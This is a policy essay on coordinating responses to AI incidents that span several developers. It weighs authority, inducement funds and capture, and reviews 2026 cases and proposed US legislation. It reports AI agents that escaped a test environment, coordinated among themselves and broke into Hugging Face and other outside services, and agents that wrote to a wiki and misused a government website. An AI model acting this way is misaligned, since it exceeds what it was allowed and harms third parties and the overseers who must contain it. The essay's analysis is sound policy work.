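# A single coordinator for AI incidents that involve several developers: authority, funds to induce cooperation, and the risk of capture

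## What is a multi-developer AI incident, and why might the response need a coordinator?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, through malfunction, misuse or unintended behaviour. Many incidents involve only one company, which can switch the system off and repair the damage alone, but others spread to several companies. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision) can leave one company's test environment through a flaw in a second company's software, use an account hosted by a third and break into the systems of a fourth. Each company then has part of the evidence and can fix part of the problem, but none has authority over the others.

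A *multi-developer incident* is an AI incident that two or more AI developers must act to contain or repair, usually with other organisations. A *responding organisation* is any developer, cloud host, contractor, victim or agency whose action is needed in the response. The *responsible party* is the organisation whose system or conduct caused the incident and which may have to pay for the response. It is nearly always a responding organisation too. This makes the response harder, because the responsible party tends to hold the best evidence and to have the most to lose by handing it over.

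One possible remedy is a *coordinator*, a single official or body named in advance to organise several organisations' response to an incident. A coordinator with *convening authority* can call the organisations together and ask them to act. One with *directive authority* can order them to act or to stop, and they face a penalty if they refuse. A coordinator could also hold an *inducement fund*, money it may spend at its discretion to get organisations to cooperate.

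Discretionary money creates two risks of its own. One is *capture*, where the organisations that deal with the coordinator may steer it towards their interests and away from the public's. The other is *distorted priorities*, where even a coordinator that has not been captured may spend according to the fund's incentives instead of where the harm is. Existing proposals for AI cover coordinators and emergency powers but appear not to give any coordinator a discretionary fund, so the evidence on such funds comes from oil spills, disasters, humanitarian aid, drug enforcement and vaccines.

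### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief dated 12 May, defines each of the activities in its title. The Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, complains that people treat these activities as interchangeable.

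Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society before any specific incident occurs, and it depends on trust. Incident reporting, usually required by a law or an agreement, is formal notice to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and often under great uncertainty.

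The Forum does not fix a definition of "incident", arguing that the right scope depends on the regulatory context, the type of risk and the system's capabilities. That is reasonable for a reporting rule, but a coordinator needs a settled definition, because somebody has to decide that an event meets the criteria before the coordinator's powers or money become available. This formal decision is a *declaration*, and two developers working from different definitions can disagree about whether an event warrants one.

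The Forum gives the lead primarily to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors may support them, as may government agencies in serious cases. This makes sense for an incident inside one company, because the engineers who built the system know how to stop it. It is much less helpful when the victim is a different organisation from the developer whose model did the damage, or when two organisations are each running a response without knowing about the other. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and they may use what they learn to improve their response plans in advance. The agreement does not put anyone in charge of a live response.

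A coordinator differs from a reporting office and from a regulator. The Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not give anyone the capacity to act on them, which requires named staff, protocols and rehearsed coordination. A regulator sets rules and punishes breaches. The same body could regulate and coordinate, but combining the roles could discourage developers from cooperating. The Forum expects companies to limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties, and a developer has much the same reason to hesitate before asking for help from an official who may later fine it.

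An investigator works out what happened, usually afterwards and on terms set by someone else. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an example. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August, studying an attack that had ended on 13 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Its own investigation process and planned repairs were out of scope. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that while drafting they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in next time, but they stood by their conclusions. None of this discredits the findings, but investigators in that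 position have no authority to tell a company to stop an evaluation or to telephone a victim.

### Who knew what, and when

The attack that METR studied is the best documented case of 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI published its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) on 21 July and updated it a week later. In August, OpenAI published a long technical report that contains most of the dates.

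A second case came to light in September. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents doing web research had been writing to a dormant German-language programming wiki since May. Tomer Simon works at Microsoft Security and previously spent years studying how people communicate in disasters.

The sources disagree on one date. OpenAI puts its first contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, but Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July. The table follows OpenAI's report.

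| Case | Date (2026) | Who knew what | Whom they told | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked an internal alert to a cyber evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | No outside notice reported | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 5–6 July | OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal package server | JFrog, maker of the server software, on 6 July, about the vulnerability | OpenAI |
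| Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not whose | The public; it had also reported to law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | 17 July | OpenAI knew of the breach from Hugging Face's notice | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 19 July | OpenAI's responders investigated a new internal alert and saw no link to Hugging Face | No outside notice reported | OpenAI |
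| Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials and found that their investigations matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI had preliminary findings | The public | OpenAI |
| Other services in the same attack | 28 July | OpenAI had found that agents used four accounts on four outside services | The service owners, one by one | OpenAI |
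| Hugging Face | 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators had finished their reports | The public | METR |
| German wiki | From May | A moderator was deleting pages that agents had written | No notice reported | Simon |
| German wiki | 4–5 September | Reuters reported the activity, which outside researchers had reconstructed; OpenAI acknowledged it | The public | Simon |

The Hugging Face attack arguably counts as a multi-developer incident because the response called for action by other developers, although one company's models did the damage and Hugging Face is primarily a host. During its forensic work, Hugging Face needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 recorded events, and it first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran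 the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The providers could have given a verified victim temporary access, but nobody was in a position to vouch for Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted it to its trusted-access programme only after the two companies had discovered their connection. The refusal seems to have done little damage, since the substitute worked well, but a victim without the hardware or skill to run a large model would have fared worse.

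### Which delays could a coordinator have shortened?

A coordinator would almost certainly have made no difference in the weeks before the break-in, because OpenAI's staff already had the warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the right evaluation, but they let it run. On 5 July they found a serious compromise and took the server offline, and the next day they told JFrog about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, and that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

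A rule requiring developers to report near-misses might have brought the matter to a coordinator. The Forum advises against extending mandatory reporting that far and prefers voluntary sharing for precursor events. Voluntary sharing seems unlikely to have worked here, because staff who did not think the signal serious enough to stop a test run would not have sent it to their competitors.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion during the week of 13 July. By 16 July it had told the police and the public, but it still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI had by then known for more than a week that its agents had compromised an internal server. The two companies spoke on 17 July about whether Hugging Face had lost any of OpenAI's data.

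They made the connection three days later, more or less by luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also reported that, during its investigation, it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

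That hostname is the best argument in this episode for a coordinator. An official with only the authority to convene developers could have collected the hostnames and accounts that Hugging Face had recovered and asked each large developer whether it recognised any. This could have saved up to a week if Hugging Face had called the official when it first detected the intrusion, or up to four days if it had called when it published its notice. Both figures are generous because OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname. Without it, the official would have had to ask a vaguer question, and a developer that had misread its own alerts could have honestly answered no.

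The time would have helped Hugging Face little, because it had closed the route and removed the intruder before anyone knew who was behind the intrusion. It might have helped OpenAI more. On 19 July, agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure again, and OpenAI traces part of that activity to keys and code that the earlier incident had left in the server's cache. If the companies had matched their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have stopped the evaluation in time to prevent some of that activity.

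Newspapers gave more attention to the total delay. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, counted roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. That figure is about right but can mislead, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Most of the ten days went on detection and two parallel investigations.

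After 20 July, lack of disclosure became a larger factor. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, and that it was unclear what had happened to the report to law enforcement. By 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), people running other AI companies were asking for a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. A few days later, a headline contrasted the two companies' disclosures: *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement. It was 37 pages long, and the outside investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked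 Hugging Face* (2026).

Some of those five weeks were unavoidable. The Forum is right that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require a finished root-cause analysis, and OpenAI was still finding affected accounts on 28 July. But other developers who run similar evaluations needed to know which controls had failed long before they needed a finished account of the incident. A coordinator could have asked for a short technical notice in the first week, but it could not have required one with convening authority alone.

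The wiki case is starker, with about four months between the first activity and the first public account. Simon doesn't say when OpenAI first noticed the activity, so we can't tell how much of the delay was late detection and how much was silence. No developer or victim appears to have called for help, so a coordinator that waited for a call would not have learned of the incident until the public account in September.

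From 20 July onward, OpenAI was at the centre of the response to the Hugging Face attack. Its lawyers retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It worked with JFrog on patches and decided which service owners to notify. It also chose the outside investigators, set their dates and picked the day of publication. There are good reasons for the company with the logs to do much of this, and Hugging Face publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But this meant the responsible party decided what everyone else learned and when.

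Even within OpenAI, it was unclear who was responsible for the response. The company is now writing a protocol that specifies which teams must join the response to a misalignment incident and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or tell affected parties. A coordinator would depend on that protocol, because a request to stop an evaluation only works if it reaches someone with the authority to stop it.

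### Why organisations hold back

Some of these delays were ordinary mistakes. Others arose from a collective action problem, in which each organisation bears the cost of its own response but most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose ten organisations face the same threat, and a proper response by any one of them costs it 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. Each response is worthwhile for the group, which gains 10 at a cost of 3, but the organisation that responds gets back only 1 and is 2 worse off. If all ten respond, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If only nine respond, the one that doesn't gets 9. Each organisation is therefore better off not responding, whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, all ten end up with nothing. In general, with *n* organisations, a cost *c* to the one that acts and a benefit *b* to each, this problem arises whenever *b* < *c* <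 *nb*.

This arithmetic leaves out the fact that incident responses often need contributions that only one organisation can make. Only the developer can stop its agents, only the vendor can issue the official patch, and only the host can close the account that holds the stolen files. An organisation in that position cannot leave the work to others, because the response fails without it. But since it knows it is needed, it can delay or refuse in order to obtain better terms. An organisation that does this is called a *holdout*.

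In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam applies this reasoning to AI companies. The safety policies that leading developers publish contain evaluations, thresholds and promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. These all concern prevention within one company, and the policies contain very little about what several organisations would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and thinks it is structural, because the benefits of being ready are spread across society while the burden falls on whoever must slow development, narrow a deployment or keep staff on standby.

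He adds reasons why a company might resist even cheap preparation. A written commitment to act when a certain trigger fires takes away the company's flexibility, and staying vague helps it bargain with regulators and competitors. Triggers are also hard to set. People stop believing them if they fire too easily, and harm builds up unseen if they fire too late. Without constant upkeep, indicators decay into periodic check-ins that warn nobody, which makes the next round of spending look even less worthwhile.

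Uncertainty about how others will act makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players had to contribute to a common pot to avert a catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred that everyone contribute. Developers who don't know how their rivals would react to an emergency are in a similar position. No single actor has authority across laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government, so these groups may have their first important conversations during a crisis.

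Mengesha argues from incentives and analogy and does not measure how much companies spend on joint response. The events of July fit his account only in part. Hugging Face worked around the clock, and OpenAI shut down models and evaluations once it understood what had happened, as one would expect of firms whose own systems were at stake. The response fell short mostly on tasks that benefited others, such as giving a victim's forensic team vetted access or sending rival laboratories an early technical warning. Even on tasks of this kind, OpenAI did more than his basic model would lead us to expect. It let outside researchers read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, perhaps because of heavy public pressure.

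The diagnosis does not by itself imply a single official. Mengesha proposes a registry in which organisations file their response plans in advance, and he thinks that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. But he also holds that responsibility for convening and escalation should be settled before a crisis, as it is in nuclear safety and public health. He considers this urgent because those fields built their habits over decades, and AI developers may not have that long.

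Simon comes closer to asking for an authority. He reads both 2026 cases as failures of coordination among the responsible organisations as well as among the agents. The fullest account of the July attack came from investigators whose text OpenAI could redact, and most of the underlying records remain sealed. The public learned of the two cases late and unevenly. OpenAI acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for such disclosures. On 16 September it published its own reporting framework, but Simon points out that this is not a standard that all the organisations in an incident have adopted.

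Simon draws a comparison with disaster response, where emergencies came to involve more channels and actors than anyone could coordinate without an agreed procedure. Responders therefore wrote a standard operating procedure together. Simon helped draft one for how Israeli and Jordanian emergency services use social media, after the services had practised on a simulated earthquake. In separate work, he and a colleague, Haklai, argue that cyber-attacks on states should count as disasters once their consequences pass a certain threshold, and that they then require a designated coordinating authority, preserved and shared evidence, and standing arrangements between public and private bodies. Simon believes the same structure applies to AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators.

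Simon does not give enough support for the step from states to companies. A government can designate an authority over its own agencies, whereas AI laboratories are rivals, often under different jurisdictions. He lists three things that should carry over: a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence, and agreed terms of independent access to it. The designated authority is not among them, and he ultimately calls for an instrument that the parties build by consensus. His employer, a cloud provider and member of the Forum, would be one of those parties. His case is therefore strongest for a shared procedure, which could have given Hugging Face a contact to call on 13 July but could not have forced anyone to answer.

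## Who can coordinate a response to an AI incident today?

As of December 2026, no official appears to be in charge of responding to an incident that spans several AI developers. Many bodies can call developers together, and the European Commission and the Chinese government can give them orders. In the United States, where most of the largest developers are based, the closest equivalent to a coordinator is a presidential task force with no basis in statute. The last column of the table covers money for the response itself and excludes what each body spends on its own staff.

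| Body | Can it convene? | Can it obtain information? | Can it give orders? | Can it spend money on the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Yes | On request; it is building a reporting system | No clear legal power | No known fund |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Yes | From developers that agree | No | No known fund |
| Department of Homeland Security (US) | Yes | Mostly from those who volunteer it | To federal civilian agencies, but not generally to AI developers | Yes, after a declaration of a significant cyber incident |
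| Unified Coordination Group under Presidential Policy Directive 41 (US) | Yes, for significant cyber incidents | Through its member agencies | Only through its members' own powers | Only from its members' own budgets |
| Gold Eagle (US) | Yes, on cyber threats | From participants | No known power | No known fund |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, through the Commission, to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | No known fund |
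| UK government | Yes | Mostly by agreement | Only through emergency regulations | From general public funds |
| Chinese government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from emergency budgets |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments only | By consent | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | By agreement | No | No known fund |

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, at its head. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The Force coordinates the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).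 Its recommendations are due 120 days after that meeting, in mid-February 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force seems to have strong convening authority. The vice-president and the defence secretary are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the vice-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Clayton's remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Another vice-chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).

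The Force has much less legal authority than its language suggests. Its leaders told AI companies in October that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. But Stan, citing Bloomberg, says that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The charter reportedly proposes only to examine whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. She has a point, because a president can dissolve a task force as quickly as he set it up. A company that wants to delay has little reason to fear a body that may not exist in a year.

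The Force's first case shows what an official can do without a statute. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said on 17 October that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. He also said that companies are responsible if their products break into websites.

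Clayton acted as a coordinator should when he identified the responsible party and told it to help the victims, without waiting for a court to settle who was liable. However, he cited no law that obliged Anthropic to comply, and no law seems to give his task force the power to compel it. The instruction presumably carried weight anyway, because a company in Anthropic's position has to consider prosecutors, government contracts and future legislation. MeriTalk does not report what Anthropic did in response.

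The case was also easy. It involved only one developer, and the named victim was a federal department that could speak for itself. The work Clayton asked for was a small burden compared with taking a popular model offline. Asking a developer to do that when it blamed a competitor's model would be a much better test of his authority. The case also provides little evidence about speed. The tests had ended by August and the Force did not exist until October, so "immediately" can only mean soon after officials found out.

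Anthropic would also need the victims' consent to patch their websites. An owner may not want to give access to the company whose agents have just misused its site. A coordinator would have to persuade the victim as well as the developer, or find a third organisation that both trust.

The Force is working through a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the Force's members met six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. These commitments might prevent some incidents, but they all concern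 controls inside one company, the same limitation Mengesha found in the developers' own safety policies.

The Force may also have trouble getting candid information because of its close ties to law enforcement. The Justice Department set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Scott Kupor, another vice-chair of the Force, has talked about officials verifying companies' compliance and pursuing enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Both activities are reasonable for a government, but neither body has announced a rule that would keep prosecutors from getting logs handed over for an incident response.

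### The older American arrangements

The United States has a procedure for coordinating the response to a serious cyber-attack, set out in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. It appears to still be in force, since no later president is known to have revoked it. The directive covers "significant" cyber incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health and safety, or similar public interests.

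Under the directive, three agencies lead different parts of the federal response at the same time. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, pursues whoever is behind the attack. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems and finds others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton now runs, supplies intelligence. The agencies work together in a Unified Coordination Group, which can bring in private companies, as it did in 2021 when attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

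An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers causes a cyber incident like any other, so the directive could apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But that attack may not have been harmful enough to count as significant. The group also cannot order a developer to stop a model, because each agency in it keeps its own powers and gains no new ones. And the procedure would not obviously apply to an AI incident without a break-in, such as a model giving out instructions for a biological weapon.

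The Department of Homeland Security can give binding cybersecurity orders to federal civilian agencies through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorised the department to issue directives and guidance expanding federal cybersecurity programmes, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). These powers help if AI agents are attacking a government network, but they do not let the department give orders to the agents' developer. The department is the only federal body in the table with a dedicated response fund, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which becomes available after a declaration.

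The same executive order made cooperation between developers and the government voluntary. Developers may give officials access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models on similar terms. Its staff could be valuable in an emergency because they may already know how the model behaves, but they have no power to demand its logs.

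A newer group, Gold Eagle, comes closer to a joint response. According to ICTbusiness' *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group*, it gives AI developers and service providers a formal way to work together on cyber threats, and the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Department of War and CISA take part. Its stated aim is a faster, prioritised response to vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It therefore starts from software flaws, and it is unclear whether it would act when the problem is a member's own model.

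Individual sectors have coordinators too. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a Treasury office shares threat information and coordinates incident responses for the financial sector. If rogue agents attacked a bank, a software vendor and a hospital at once, three federal offices could each reasonably claim to lead.

### Europe, Britain, China and the industry's own body

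The EU has the clearest power to give orders. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice that providers can follow to meet their duties allows two days for an initial report when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

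These regulatory powers only partly suit a live emergency. They apply to the provider and its model, so the AI Office cannot use them to make a victim share evidence or a rival developer lend its engineers. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was using an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the Office's authority over a similar case could be disputed.

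Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory power over developers and tests their models with their consent. In a crisis, ministers can coordinate departments through the government's emergency committee, known as COBR. They can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which can include orders to companies, but only if the emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven.

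China's system gives organisations the least room to refuse. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI safety incidents as well as more familiar disasters. The Emergency Response Law allows officials to direct organisations and requisition property, with compensation, and requires governments to budget for emergencies. Rules in force since November 2025 also require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is affected. On paper, China therefore has a coordinator with money and the authority to give orders. But that authority covers only organisations that China can control, which excludes the American companies behind most of the incidents of 2026.

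The US government announced on 25 September that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other and the attack looked like a deliberate state operation. But it connects governments, and each government would still need someone in its own country who could get a developer to act.

The Frontier Model Forum can quickly reach the safety staff of six large companies. But Hugging Face and most potential victims are not members, and a member that ignored the Forum would face no legal penalty.

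### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in July 2026 would give American officials power to order developers to stop. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the more detailed one, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the US House of Representatives (2026) with Trahan's backing. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and write most of the rules. However, the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to issue emergency orders, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement.

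An order could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before issuing one. That is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

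The procedure has two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary cannot repeat it without materially different facts.
- **Final order.** The Secretary must set out the finding and its factual basis in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for further periods of up to 90 days by making a new finding each time.

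A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer used all ten days and the Secretary all 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The developer could appeal that court's decision. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court decided otherwise. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer would apparently have no ordinary way to challenge it, even though the developer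 might have lost 45 days of business.

That rule is harsh, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If a court could suspend an order in the first week, any developer with good lawyers could keep a dangerous model running while the judge learned the facts. The limit on repeating provisional orders gives some protection against abuse, but a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could still do considerable damage in 45 days.

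Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue the suspended activity, probably including a cloud host that kept running the model.

The bill's main weakness in a multi-developer incident is that the Secretary could only order developers to stop. The Secretary could not make a developer give its logs to a victim, share a technical warning with competitors or lend staff. An order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has gone. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to repair its own model, but much less reason to help anyone else deal with the damage.

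The reporting rules might have made more difference in July. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had reason to believe one had occurred, and "loss of control" of a model counts. The bill exempts some deceptive behaviour during tests, but not loss of control. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. If they had recognised this as loss of control, the report would have been due on 8 July, several days before Hugging Face detected its intruder. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the people who misread the signals would have had to decide whether the term applied.

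Even a prompt report might not have reached a potential victim or another developer, because the bill sets up no route for warning them. The Under Secretary would have to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. The bill would at least create a contact list by requiring every large developer to register three points of contact.

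The FRONTIER Act contains no money for a response. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the registration system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other bill comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the announcement by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Developers need this ability to comply with a legal order to stop a system, and the FRONTIER Act largely leaves it to them to build it.

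Under a bill proposed in the US House, the Department of Homeland Security could issue emergency orders in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's summary mentions no time limit on the orders, no appeal and no money for the response.

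Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It would apply only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also give developers 15 days to report. If those days were counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the company could have waited until 4 August.

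The revenue threshold could leave another gap. A system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers it to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have no revenue from that year, so it could be exempt when people know least about it, unless the final rules counted earlier versions as the same system.

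Passing both bills as they stand could create a conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's orders. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Without that cross-reference, a developer could argue that neither a Homeland Security shutdown order on those grounds nor an instruction from Clayton to suspend a model was enforceable. A request to help a victim would be less open to this argument because it does not limit the model.

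### After the elections

Neither bill had passed by late November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January, when any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse and need reintroducing.

Lieu wants his bill passed before then. He has since won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, which should help him in the new Congress if the bill doesn't pass in time. The FRONTIER Act is disputed because, as introduced, it would prevent states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but had not published a revised text a week later. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

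Other members of Congress have proposed different institutions. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, with no power to regulate or punish, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could produce better accounts than investigations held on a developer's terms, but it would need a majority vote to open a case and is not designed to run the response while an incident is under way. Two more sweeping bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced AI development until the department was staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

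The choice of coordinator may depend partly on which congressional committee would oversee it. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to Commerce and the Kill Switch Act would give them to Homeland Security, and each department has its own committees. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

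### Proposals for an AI coordinator

Before any of these incidents, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had suggested something closer to a coordinator. Their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), borrowed a procedure from software security. A "finder", such as a developer or outside tester, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator assesses the report and passes it to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the threat.

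This design was meant for newly discovered capabilities that nobody had yet used to do harm. Its coordinator would be a clearing house for information but would not give orders. A clearing house that accepted incident evidence could have circulated Hugging Face's hostname in July, which none of the emergency orders in the two bills would have done.

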